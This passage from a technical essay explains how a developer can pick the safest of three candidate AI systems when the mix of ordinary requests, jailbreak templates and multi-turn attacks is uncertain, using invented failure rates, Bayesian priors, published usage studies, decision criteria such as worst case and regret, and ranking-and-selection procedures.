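(α_c + n_c) / (sum of all the α's + total cases logged).

Setting every α to 1 makes all mixes equally likely. On the map, this flat prior gives A a 25% chance of being best, B 45% and C 30%. The log of 50 cases changes the three α values to 33, 11 and 9. The expected multi-turn share is then 9/53, or 17%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A now has a 35% chance of being best, B 65% and C practically none.

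With so few cases, the prior still affects the result. Suppose the developer expects a mix of about 70%, 20% and 10%, based on an earlier product, and gives this belief the weight of ten cases by setting the α's to 7, 2 and 1. With the same log, A then has a 51% chance of being best.

A prior also helps with rare categories, such as an attack type that happens not to appear in a log of 100 cases. With three categories and the flat prior, the missing type's expected share under the posterior is about 1% instead of zero, and there is a 5% chance that its actual share exceeds 2.9%.

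A category that the developer never listed has zero probability in the prior, and its probability stays zero after any amount of data. A similar problem arises when the analyst assumes the wrong family of distributions for a numerical input. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the member of that family closest to the truth, and the analyst becomes more and more certain of a wrong distribution.

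Stale logs also produce false certainty. If multi-turn attacks made up 10% of 5,000 conversations from last year, the posterior has a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point around that share, even if traffic has since changed. A developer who suspects a change can widen the posterior by counting each old case as a fraction of a case. The same correction is sensible when cases are not independent. If one attacker sent six of the eight multi-turn attacks in a log, those six are much weaker evidence about future traffic than six attacks from different people.

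A prior over categories is easy to update with counts, but many other priors have no such simple update. He and Song explain that in those cases the analyst can draw a random sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes considerable computing. The sample is a finite list of plausible distributions, so it suits selection procedures that process scenarios one by one.

The bootstrap needs no prior. If the developer redraws the log of 50 cases thousands of times, A is best in about 44% of the redrawn logs and B in nearly all the rest. These percentages measure how much the estimate would vary between logs. They differ from the 35% and 65% above mainly because the flat prior added an imaginary case to each category, which raised the expected multi-turn share from 16% to 17%.

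He and Song recommend working directly with the observations when the distribution's family is unknown, because the distribution of the observed cases approaches the true one, whatever its shape, as the log grows. This approach is weak when the log is short, because a log redrawn from it cannot contain any input that the original lacked.

There is also a practical trap in running new tests on every redrawn log. With R runs per redraw, the variance of the averages is

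V + σ²/R,

where V is the part due to the log and σ²/R is sampling noise. In the invented example, with 500 runs per redraw, A's average would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, but the log accounts for only 1.4. Barton and colleagues found that such intervals are too wide when the noise is large. Instead of adding runs, they pull each redraw's average towards the overall average, multiplying its distance by roughly √(V / (V + σ²/R)). The spread that remains is then about what the log alone would produce. With scores kept separate by category, the developer needs no new runs in the first place.

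### Every distribution within a stated distance

A developer can also build the ambiguity set from every mix close to the estimated one, which requires a measure of distance. The simplest is *total variation*, which for category shares is the share of traffic that would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. The unlucky log's estimate is 64%, 20% and 16%. Moving 1.3 points from multi-turn attacks to direct requests is enough to put A back in first place, while making C the best would require moving 33 points from direct requests to multi-turn attacks. An ambiguity set with a radius of 5 points therefore includes mixes where A is best and mixes where B is best, but none where C is best.

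Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an estimated mix p̂ and a possible mix q is

Σ p̂_c log(p̂_c / q_c).

Its advantage is that the developer can use statistical theory to choose a radius. If q is the true mix and n is large, 2n times the divergence roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so with three categories the developer can include every mix whose divergence is below 5.99/(2n). For 50 cases, that limit is about 0.06, and the set includes multi-turn shares from about 6% to 31%. Again, either A or B can win, depending on the mix.

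The order of p̂ and q in the formula determines whether the set can include attacks that are absent from the log. As written above, the divergence stays finite when q includes a category with no logged cases. If the developer adds attacks hidden in documents as a fourth category, and the log contains none, the limit rises to 0.078 and the set includes mixes in which these attacks make up up to 7.5% of inputs. With p̂ and q swapped, the divergence is infinite for any mix that includes these attacks, so the set excludes them all. But a set that includes the new category is of little use until the developer has measured how often each candidate fails on it.

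Like Song and Nelson's margins, the calculated radius covers only sampling error. If traffic has changed since the developer collected the log, the true mix may lie far outside the set, where the guarantee gives no protection. A larger radius reduces this risk but adds barely plausible mixes, until eventually every candidate performs best on some mix in the set. A developer choosing a radius by judgement can at least check how far real traffic has shifted in the past, which usage studies have begun to measure.

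### Expert judgement

A product with no users yet may have no suitable log, in which case the analyst has to rely on what people in the field believe. An expert's single best guess is of limited use, so it is better to ask for a range as well and convert the two answers into a prior.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a security specialist estimates the multi-turn share at 10% and is about 90% sure that it is below 20%. A Dirichlet prior with parameters of 2 for multi-turn attacks and a total of 18 for everything else fits both answers. The parameters add up to 20, so the specialist is in effect claiming to know as much as 20 logged cases would show, which is easier to question than the original percentages. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and an analyst who thinks this has happened can halve the parameters, which keeps the best guess and widens the range.

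If one specialist expects ordinary traffic and another expects a coordinated campaign, averaging their answers produces a mix that neither expects. Keeping the two as separate scenarios lets the developer see whether the disagreement affects the choice. The analyst should also avoid giving any share a probability of exactly zero. If a specialist says that multi-turn attacks can never exceed 40% of inputs, and the prior gives larger shares zero probability, the posterior will too, whatever later logs contain.

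### What usage studies have measured

AI companies have recently published large studies of what people ask their systems to do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million consumer-plan conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. No researcher read any of these messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Sheahan and Carroll later used to predict misbehaviour.

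| Topic of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

The falls in the table add up to about 19 points, so at least that much of the traffic moved between topics within a year. Over a similar period, from June 2024 to June 2025, the share of work-related messages fell from 47% to 27%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing their habits rather than to new users arriving. So even if a developer's customers stay the same, the mix of requests they send may change.

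In the January edition of the Economic Index, a recurring report on the use of Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai, its consumer service, with the interface developers and businesses use to build Claude into their own software. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of the consumer conversations and 46% of the traffic through the developer interface. If a test set matched one service's mix of tasks, its share of computing and mathematical tasks would be off by 12 percentage points for the other.

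Three months later, coursework on Claude.ai had fallen from 19% of conversations to 12%, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The holiday effect should reverse when term begins, but the shift toward casual users may last.

Each of those editions relied on about a week of data. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found large swings within a week. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who logged a million conversations on one weekend would have almost no sampling error but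 would still overstate the weekly share of personal use by about ten points.

These studies measure topics, not the share of multi-turn attacks, but they give some idea of how large a radius might need to be. In the invented example, A loses its lead if 4.7 percentage points of traffic move from direct requests to multi-turn attacks. Topic shares on Claude.ai moved by at least seven points in three months. If attack categories change even roughly as quickly, a radius based only on the size of last quarter's log is too small.

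Borrowing another company's usage shares is even riskier. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming, and they cite an earlier study that put programming at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute part of the difference to the kinds of people who use each service, and note that the Claude study included only conversations that might involve a work task.

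Claude use also differs by country. Software-related tasks made up 45.2% of use in India, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* puts programming, analysis and systems at 25.9% of use in Uruguay.

### What the logs leave out

The shares also depend on what the researchers count. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. Counting jobs instead would give coding a smaller share of the traffic.

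The number of turns varies just as much with the product. In the June edition, Anthropic reports that the typical conversation producing a blog post took 13 exchanges in its chat and office products, while the typical Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. A developer estimating how often users hold long conversations would get very different answers from Claude Code than from the chat and office products.

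Privacy rules and user choices remove some cases before anyone counts them. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and logged-out users. They also excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned. Excluding banned accounts is reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but a developer who wants to know how often people attack a system would lose some of the most relevant cases. When the researchers linked usage to occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users, so rare groups appeared only as part of broader ones.

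User surveys also have gaps. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's 2026 survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage were women, and women used Claude Code less than men.

A company with access to its own conversation logs can search them for categories missing from its list. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, that groups conversations by similarity without a preset list of topics. Anthropic contrasts this with evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), which depend on knowing what to look for. A developer could learn from a new cluster of attacks that its list needs another category, but only after somebody has tried such an attack on a system whose logs the developer can search.

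Outside researchers have less data to work with. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design studies and run them on Claude usage data through the same tool, and it released aggregate data from the project. Aggregates can help an evaluator estimate usage shares, but testing the three candidate systems requires actual prompts, which public collections such as WildChat contain. WildChat has little agentic work, and it also has a selection problem. Its conversations come from users of a third-party chatbot who agreed to publication, and people who would refuse may use AI differently.

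An evaluator can weight public prompts by each category's share in a recent usage study, but this cannot add missing categories or update the prompts within a category. For attacks, the developer's own moderation records are probably a better starting point than public prompts or usage studies, as long as they include banned accounts. These records still describe attacks on an earlier system, and attackers can change their methods once a new one is released.

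## What "best" can mean when the distribution is uncertain

After listing the plausible input distributions, a developer still has to decide what makes one candidate the best. In the invented example, suppose three mixes of direct requests, jailbreak templates and multi-turn attacks are plausible, and the developer gives each mix a probability.

| Invented mean failure rates, in percent | Shares | Probability | A | B | C |
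|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Heavier attacks | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Campaign | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 10 |

Each candidate is the best under one mix, and more test runs would only confirm this. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, calls it "objectively rational" to prefer an option if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. By that standard the developer can't rank any two candidates, because A beats B and C in ordinary traffic but loses to both in a campaign, and B beats C except in a campaign. To choose, the developer needs a rule that reduces each candidate's three failure rates to a single score.

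He and Song point out that such a rule has a practical benefit because it makes the uncertainty about the inputs part of the definition of "best". The selection procedure then has only sampling noise to control, and enough test runs can achieve any promised probability of correct selection. But a promise of 95% now means a 95% chance of finding the candidate with the best score under the rule, which may not be the best candidate in deployment.

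### Six ways to score a candidate

Let F_b be one of the plausible distributions, w_b its probability, and η_i(F_b) the mean failure rate of candidate i under it. Let F̂ be the developer's single best guess at the distribution, which here is ordinary traffic.

| Criterion (invented example, in percent) | Score of candidate i | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | η_i(F̂) | 5.6 | 6.5 | 10 | A |
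| Average | Σ w_b η_i(F_b) | 10.44 | 8.09 | 10 | B |
| Tail, worst 30% | average of η_i over the worst 30% of probability | 19.6 | 11.0 | 10 | C |
| Tail, worst 50% | average of η_i over the worst 50% of probability | 15.28 | 9.68 | 10 | B |
| Worst case | max over b of η_i(F_b) | 19.6 | 11.0 | 10 | C |
| Maximum regret | max over b of [η_i(F_b) − min over j of η_j(F_b)] | 9.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | B |
| Most probable best | total w_b of the mixes where i is best | 50 | 20 | 30 | A |

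The lowest score wins, except in the last row, where the highest does.

### The best guess and the average

He and Song describe testing on a single estimate as the most common approach, and an ad hoc one, because the analyst hopes that the best candidate under F̂ is also the best under the true distribution. It requires no probabilities or list of alternatives. But in the example, the developer picks A without considering the 30% chance that A will fail on 19.6% of inputs.

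Averaging over the possible mixes, weighted by the developer's probabilities, takes account of the uncertainty, and choosing B minimises the expected number of harmful answers. When results are separated by category, the calculation is short, because a candidate's average failure rate equals its failure rate under the average mix, which here is 51% direct requests, 22% templates and 27% multi-turn attacks. A developer who took that mix as the single best guess would also choose B. This shortcut doesn't work for a queue, because waiting time is not linear in the arrival rate.

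Averaging requires probabilities that the developer may not trust, but a wide range of probabilities can lead to the same choice. If the probability of heavier attacks stays at 20%, B has the lowest average whenever the probability of a campaign is between about 5% and 72%.

He and Song object that an average can leave the decision-maker exposed to poor performance when results vary a lot between distributions. Suppose another candidate failed on 29% of multi-turn attacks and on nothing else. Its average would be 7.8%, slightly better than B's, but in a campaign it would fail on 17.4% of inputs, compared with 11% for B. A developer who releases one system, once, may not want to accept that risk for a gain of a quarter of a percentage point.

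### The worst case and ambiguity aversion

Scoring each candidate by its worst mean across a set of distributions doesn't require assigning probabilities to those distributions. The mathematician Abraham Wald recommended this approach in 1950 for problems where the experimenter has no prior. The best-known argument for it starts from a betting experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

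Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other has black and red balls in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People commonly have no preference between the colours, but would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. No probability for the second urn fits these choices, because someone who thought black had less than an even chance there would have to think red had more, and should then prefer to bet on red from that urn.

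Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, the standard account at the time, imply that a person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people neither follow the axioms in such cases nor wish to, even on reflection.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choices by supposing that the person considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. For example, if the second urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour has a 40% chance of winning in its worst case, compared with 50% for the first urn.

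Their formal argument uses hedging. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn. The chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains. Mixing two equally attractive bets therefore produces a better bet than either, which the usual independence axiom rules out. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken that axiom so that it covers only mixtures with a bet whose prospects do not depend on the unknown facts. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally attractive options is at least as good as either one. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms and some ordinary consistency requirements exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions.

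The theorem shows that worst-case ranking is a coherent way to choose, but it doesn't determine what belongs in the set. A developer could apply worst-case ranking to a range of probabilities for the three mixes instead of to the mixes themselves. If the developer is confident that the probability of a campaign is between 20% and 40%, and the probability of heavier attacks stays at 20%, the worst average is 11.8% for A, 8.5% for B and 10% for C, so the developer picks B. The choice changes to C only if the range extends above about 72%, where B's average passes C's. Ellsberg's account of how people choose is closer to this milder version, which uses a range of probabilities. He thought that people act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

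*A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) repeats a common objection to the worst case, that a badly chosen set leads to decisions that do poorly under much more realistic conditions. C does one point better than B in a campaign and 3.5 points worse in ordinary traffic. The worst-case choice would still be C if the developer thought the chance of a campaign was 1% instead of 30%.

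It also depends heavily on the size of the set. Start from ordinary traffic and suppose that up to a fraction r of all inputs may move from direct requests to multi-turn attacks. The worst mean failure rates, in percent, are then

A: 5.6 + 28r, B: 6.5 + 9r, C: 10.

| Largest shift r allowed (invented example) | A | B | C | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 10 | A |
| 0.04 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 10 | A |
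| 0.10 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 10 | B |
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 10 | B |
| 0.40 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 10 | C |

The choice changes at the same two crossings as before, now at r of about 0.047 (from A to B) and 0.389 (from B to C). For every r, the mix with the most multi-turn attacks is the worst one for both A and B, so the developer is choosing the best candidate under that single mix. This worst-case analysis therefore relies on one pessimistic guess about the mix, and most of the judgement goes into choosing r. A developer who allows for a shift of seven points, about as far as some topic shares on Claude.ai moved in three months, will choose B.

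### Averaging over the bad outcomes

An analyst can compromise between the average and the worst case by averaging over only the worst part of the probability. Zhou and Xie proposed a framework for this in 2015, which Wu and colleagues call *Bayesian risk optimisation*. The analyst starts with a posterior over input distributions, works out how a candidate's mean varies over it, and applies a risk measure from finance.

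One such measure is *value at risk*, a high quantile of the candidate's mean. For a tail containing a fraction s of the probability, it is the lowest value v_i such that

P(η_i ≤ v_i) ≥ 1 − s.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the tail beyond that quantile. Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, write it in a form that also works for a short list of distributions:

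CVaR_i = v_i + (1/s) Σ w_b max(0, η_i(F_b) − v_i).

For B and the worst 50%, v is 6.5, and the formula gives 6.5 + (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 4.5)/0.5 = 9.68. This is lower than C's constant score of 10, so B wins. For the worst 30%, which is exactly the campaign, C wins. The ranking changes when the tail is about 43%. The score approaches the ordinary average as the tail grows to cover everything, and the worst case as the tail shrinks towards nothing.

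Zhu and colleagues have in mind decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, a call centre may owe penalties if it answers too few calls on time, and it can't easily bring in more operators once it has set its staffing. Its manager needs to know how bad the average service could be if the demand estimates are wrong.

The quantile alone is easier to explain than the tail average, but He and Song note that it doesn't reflect extremely poor performance beyond the chosen point. With s at 30%, the value at risk is 8.8 for A, 7.7 for B and 10 for C. A's value would stay at 8.8 no matter how badly A did in a campaign.

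Another option is to add a multiple of the variance to the average. Wu and colleagues warn that the sum is not strictly a measure of risk, because it can favour a candidate that is worse everywhere. B's variance across the three mixes is about 3.8, so its average plus its variance is 11.9. A candidate that failed on 11.1% of inputs under every mix would score 11.1 and rank ahead of B, although B has the lower failure rate under all three.

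Sampling noise inflates tail scores, as it inflates the spread between redrawn logs. If an analyst makes a batch of runs under each of many distributions drawn from the posterior and averages the worst batches, some batches will be among the worst only because of bad luck. C's true rate is 10% under every mix, but with 500 runs per batch, its worst 30% of batches would average about 11.6%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as both the number of draws and the number of runs per draw grow.

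The developer's main difficulty is choosing s. The example gives no reason to prefer a tail of 30% to one of 50%, yet the choice of candidate depends on which is used. Using a small tail also means relying on the probability of rare and extreme mixes, which is usually the part of the prior the developer knows least about.

### Regret

Savage suggested another criterion, under which the developer picks the candidate whose largest regret is smallest. A candidate's regret under a given mix is its failure rate minus that of the best candidate for that mix. B's regret is never more than one point. C's could reach 4.4 points, if traffic turned out to be ordinary, and A's could reach 9.6.

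Like the worst case, regret can be computed without probabilities, but it also penalises excessive caution, and here it is much less sensitive to the size of the set. Suppose that up to a fraction r of inputs may move from direct requests to multi-turn attacks. A has the smallest maximum regret when r is below about 0.095, and B has the smallest for larger r, up to the point where every direct request may become a multi-turn attack.

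The weakness of regret is that the ranking of two candidates can depend on a third. Suppose the developer adds a candidate D that fails on 15% of direct requests, 10% of templates and 1% of multi-turn attacks. Its mean failure rate is 12.6% in ordinary traffic, 10.7% under heavier attacks and 5.6% in a campaign.

| Maximum regret, in points (invented example) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
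| Without D | 9.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | – |
| With D | 14.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

Adding D would make the developer switch from B to C, although nothing about B or C has changed and D is not chosen. Anyone who can influence the shortlist can therefore influence the result. Under the average, the tail average and the worst case, each candidate's score depends only on its own failure rates, so adding D could make D the winner but could not reverse the order of B and C.

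### The most probable best

The remaining criterion is closest to the original aim of ranking and selection. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* defines a candidate's preference probability as the probability, over the uncertain distribution, that it performs at least as well as every other candidate. If these probabilities are sound, picking the candidate with the highest one gives the developer the greatest chance of picking the best candidate. Medical researchers have used the same idea to calculate how likely each treatment is to be the most cost-effective.

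If one candidate has a preference probability of 95%, errors in the input distribution are unlikely to have led to the wrong choice. A split of 50%, 20% and 30%, as in the example, suggests that more deployment data would be useful.

But this criterion counts a narrow win the same as a large one. A leads B by 0.9 points in ordinary traffic and trails it by 8.6 in a campaign, but the calculation uses only the probability of each mix. B is the least likely of the three to be best, yet it has the lowest average and the smallest maximum regret, because it is a close second whenever it loses.

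Similar candidates can also split the probability of being best. Suppose the developer enters two versions of A, and ordinary traffic is two slightly different mixes, each with a probability of 25% and each favouring a different version. Each version then has a preference probability of 25%, so C becomes the candidate most likely to be best, at 30%.

Song (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Risk Set Inference for Robust Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, again accounts for the size of the gap. Song defines a candidate's *risk set* as all rivals that are better by more than δ with a probability above α. With δ at two points and α at 25%, the risk set of A contains B and C, since both are far better in a campaign. The risk set of C contains A and B, which are far better in ordinary traffic, and the risk set of B is empty.

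### Choosing a criterion

Fan and colleagues designed selection procedures for the worst case, but they consider this approach and averaging "equally important". They advise decision-makers to look at a problem from different perspectives to understand the risks of a decision. The developer in the example can do this with almost no extra work, since every score comes from the same nine failure rates by category.

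Choosing B over A means accepting 0.9 more failures per hundred inputs in ordinary traffic to avoid 8.6 in a campaign, which looks like a good trade unless a campaign is very unlikely. Choosing C over B means accepting 3.5 more in ordinary traffic to avoid 1 in a campaign. That would be hard to justify unless failures during a campaign did far more damage than the same number at other times. A developer who could withdraw the system within hours of an attack would have even less reason to choose C.

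With enough data the disagreement between most of the criteria disappears. Wu and colleagues show that, if the analyst has the right family of distributions, the average and tail scores all converge on the candidate's true mean as observations accumulate. With n observations, the tail score is roughly

η_i(F̂) + k σ_i/√n,

where σ_i²/n is the variance of the candidate's estimated mean and k depends on the tail, at about 1.16 for the worst 30% and 2.06 for the worst 5%. The second term is a penalty for sensitivity to the inputs, and σ is about three times as large for A as for B.

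Suppose the developer drops the three mixes and relies on a log whose shares happen to match ordinary traffic exactly. Using the worst 30%, the developer picks B if the log has fewer than about 50 cases and A if it has more. Using the worst 5%, the developer switches to A at about 160 cases. But if the developer uses a worst-case analysis that always allows for a shift of five points from direct requests to multi-turn attacks, B remains the choice even after a million cases.

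## Selecting by worst-case performance

The worst-case criterion scores each candidate by its highest mean failure rate over the ambiguity set and picks the candidate with the lowest score. The tables so far took every failure rate as exact, so finding the scores was simple arithmetic. With real test results, the developer has to estimate a mean for each *scenario*, that is, each pairing of a candidate with a plausible input distribution. For k candidates and m distributions there are km scenarios, and the developer wants the candidate that achieves

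min over i [ max over j of η_i(F_j) ].

The inner problem is to find the distribution under which each candidate does worst, and the outer problem is to compare the candidates' worst means. Noise inflates worst-case scores just as it inflates tail scores. With 500 runs of each scenario in the invented example, the highest of C's three averages would be about 11.1% on average instead of 10%, which erases its lead over B, whose worst mean is 11%.

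### The two-stage procedure

Fan and colleagues designed procedures guaranteed to select, with probability at least 1 − α, a candidate whose worst mean is within δ of the lowest worst mean. The indifference zone therefore applies to differences between worst means. The procedures don't have to identify the distribution that is worst for the winner, because the developer only needs to choose a candidate to release.

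The simpler of their two procedures works in two stages:

1. Run every scenario n₀ times, where n₀ is a small number such as 10.
2. For every pair of scenarios, calculate the variance S² of the difference between their scores.
3. Use the largest of these variances to calculate N, the total number of runs per scenario, and make the remaining N − n₀ runs.
4. Take each candidate's highest average, and pick the candidate for which this is lowest.

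The formula for the number of runs is

N = h²S² / (δ/2)²,

rounded up. The constant h is a quantile of Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated the variances from only n₀ runs.

The formula contains δ/2 because errors in the two layers can add up. Suppose a rival's true worst mean is more than δ above the best candidate's. Noise may lead the developer to mistake another of the rival's scenarios for its worst, and that scenario's mean may be lower by some amount δ_I. The outer comparison then has to detect a gap as small as δ − δ_I. The smaller of the two tolerances, δ_I and δ − δ_I, determines how many runs the developer needs, so setting both to δ/2 requires the fewest runs. Halving the tolerance from δ to δ/2 quadruples the number of runs.

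The value of h depends on how many comparisons share the permitted error probability α. Fan and colleagues prove that k + m − 2 comparisons are enough. A more obvious approach compares the best candidate's worst scenario with each of the other km − 1 scenarios and allows each comparison an error probability of α/(km − 1).

The invented example shows why. C is the best candidate by this criterion, so the selection can go wrong only if one of C's averages is too high or a rival's highest average is too low. Guarding against the first error takes m − 1 comparisons, between C's worst scenario and its others. Guarding against the second takes one comparison per rival, because a rival's highest average can't be lower than the average for its true worst scenario. For example, if A's average in a campaign is above C's highest average, A won't be selected, whatever its averages for ordinary traffic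 and heavier attacks.

For ten candidates and ten distributions, this reduces the number of comparisons from 99 to 18. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, using the larger number required about 50% to 90% more runs.

### The cost in the invented example

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence with δ set to two percentage points. Suppose also that the runs are independent and the variances are known, so h comes from the normal distribution. A pass-or-fail run with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p). The difference between A and B in a campaign has the largest variance, 0.196 × 0.804 + 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.255.

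| Invented example | Comparisons | h | Largest variance of a difference | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic taken as known | 2 | 1.96 | 0.151 | about 1,450 |
| Three mixes, k + m − 2 rule | 4 | 2.24 | 0.255 | about 12,800 |
| Three mixes, km − 1 rule | 8 | 2.50 | 0.255 | about 15,900 |

Allowing for three mixes multiplies the runs per scenario by almost nine. Halving δ accounts for a factor of 4, the noisier results in a campaign for 1.7, and the additional comparisons for 1.3. There are also nine scenarios instead of three, so the total rises from about 4,300 runs to 115,500.

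With this many runs, the procedure guarantees only that the developer will not select A. B's worst mean is one point above C's, which is inside the indifference zone, so either would count as a good selection. To guarantee C, the developer would have to set δ just below one point and make more than 51,000 runs per scenario. The guarantee is conservative, though, and with 12,800 runs the procedure would pick C about 99% of the time. When Fan and colleagues tested their procedures with a target of 95%, the proportion of correct selections rounded to 100% in every case.

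A developer who keeps results separate by category can halve the number of runs, because each run then counts towards all three mixes. About 6,400 runs of each candidate in each category, or 57,500 in total, would give the same guarantee.

### Eliminating scenarios and candidates early

The two-stage procedure tests A as thoroughly as C, although A's poor results in a campaign would be obvious almost at once. Fan and colleagues' sequential procedure stops testing such candidates early. It starts with a small batch of runs of every scenario and then repeats four steps:

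1. Within each candidate, drop any distribution whose average is clearly below the average for another distribution, since it is not that candidate's worst.
2. Drop any candidate whose highest average is clearly above another candidate's highest average. All its remaining scenarios go with it.
3. Stop if one candidate is left, or if the remaining candidates' worst means are certain enough to lie within δ of each other.
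4. Otherwise, run each surviving scenario once more.

"Clearly" has an exact meaning. Let n be the number of runs so far and let τ = n/S². Two averages differ clearly when the gap between them exceeds

√[(c + log(τ + 1))(τ + 1)] / τ, where c = −2 log(2β)

and β is the error probability allowed for one comparison. This threshold shrinks as runs accumulate, but slowly enough that the developer can check it after every run without inflating the error rate. Step 2 adds a second margin of the same form, in case the highest average of the candidate it is about to drop is too high by luck.

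The procedure has to divide α among km − 1 comparisons. The smaller count is valid only if every candidate's true worst scenario stays in the test to the end. Here, unlucky early results can remove that scenario, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The guarantee is also weaker than the two-stage procedure's, because Fan and colleagues prove it only in the limit as α approaches zero. In return, the results don't have to be normally distributed.

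In the simulations, the sequential procedure needed far fewer runs, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The reduction was largest with many scenarios and a small δ. Once δ was no larger than the best candidate's lead, reducing δ further added almost no runs, because the procedure usually stopped when one candidate remained.

The invented example is less favourable. A would drop out within about 600 runs per scenario, but C leads B by only one point, so the procedure would usually continue until it could confirm that the two are within two points. That takes up to 38,700 runs of each of the four remaining scenarios (B in a campaign, and all three of C's), or about 155,000 runs in total, which is more than the two-stage procedure needs. If B failed on 13% of inputs in a campaign instead of 11%, it would drop out after roughly 5,000 runs per scenario and the total would be about 25,000.

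### Staffing a queue and scheduling operations

A procedure can reliably find the candidate with the best worst-case performance, but that candidate may not be a good choice in practice. Fan and colleagues examined this with a simulated service point that has one to ten servers. Customers leave if they wait too long, and the cost combines staffing, waiting and lost customers. Service times are lognormal, but the analyst doesn't know this. The analyst sees 50 or 500 past service times, builds an ambiguity set by testing fitted lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions, and selects the number of servers with the lowest worst-case cost. A second analyst follows common practice and uses only the best-fitting distribution. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times at each of three levels of variability.

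| Standard deviation of service times, as a multiple of their mean (50 observations) | Extra cost of using the best fit | Extra cost when the best fit was the wrong family |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 7.3 | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 5.3% | 31.3% |

These are differences in average cost under the true distribution. They somewhat surprised Fan and colleagues, because a cautious choice normally raises the average cost in exchange for protection in bad cases. Here it lowered the average cost because the best-fitting family was the wrong one in 17% to 18% of repetitions, and those mistakes added more to the average than caution did. With 500 observations the wrong families almost never passed the test, so the two analysts did equally well. An analyst who knew the true distribution would still have done better than either, with costs 1.7% to 7.4% below those of the worst-case choice at 50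 observations.

The advantage depends heavily on how variable the service times are. It is barely detectable at the lowest level of variability, and few real service points have a standard deviation 90 times the mean.

The second study used records of caesarean sections from the Chinese hospital mentioned earlier. Four obstetricians each perform one operation in the same room, and the planner chooses among the 24 possible orders. An operation that starts late incurs a waiting cost, and finishing after the session ends incurs an overtime cost. Fan and colleagues treated each doctor's full records as the truth and gave the planner a random 20%, 50% or 80% of them, or between 11 and 110 cases per doctor. The planner fitted six distribution families to each doctor's cases, and typically three or four passed the test. Combining the families that passed for all four doctors gave roughly 100 to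 200 joint distributions, and therefore thousands of scenarios.

Fan and colleagues compared the worst-case order with three others: one based on the best-fitting distributions, one based directly on the sampled cases, and one from a respected rule of thumb that puts the most predictable operations first. Over 1,000 repetitions, the worst-case order had the lowest average cost and the lowest costs on bad days, and its cost varied least with the sample the planner received. The rule of thumb usually came second, but its cost at the 70th and 80th percentiles was sometimes more than 10% higher than that of the worst-case order.

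### Allocating a fixed budget

A developer may instead have a fixed number of runs and want to make the best use of them. Gao, Xiao and colleagues presented an allocation rule for this case in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty* (2016) and published the full derivation in 2017. They start from an upper bound on the probability of a wrong selection. The bound is a sum over every rival and every distribution, which gives m(k − 1) terms for k candidates and m distributions. Each term is the probability that the best candidate's average under that distribution comes out higher than the rival's average under the rival's own worst distribution.

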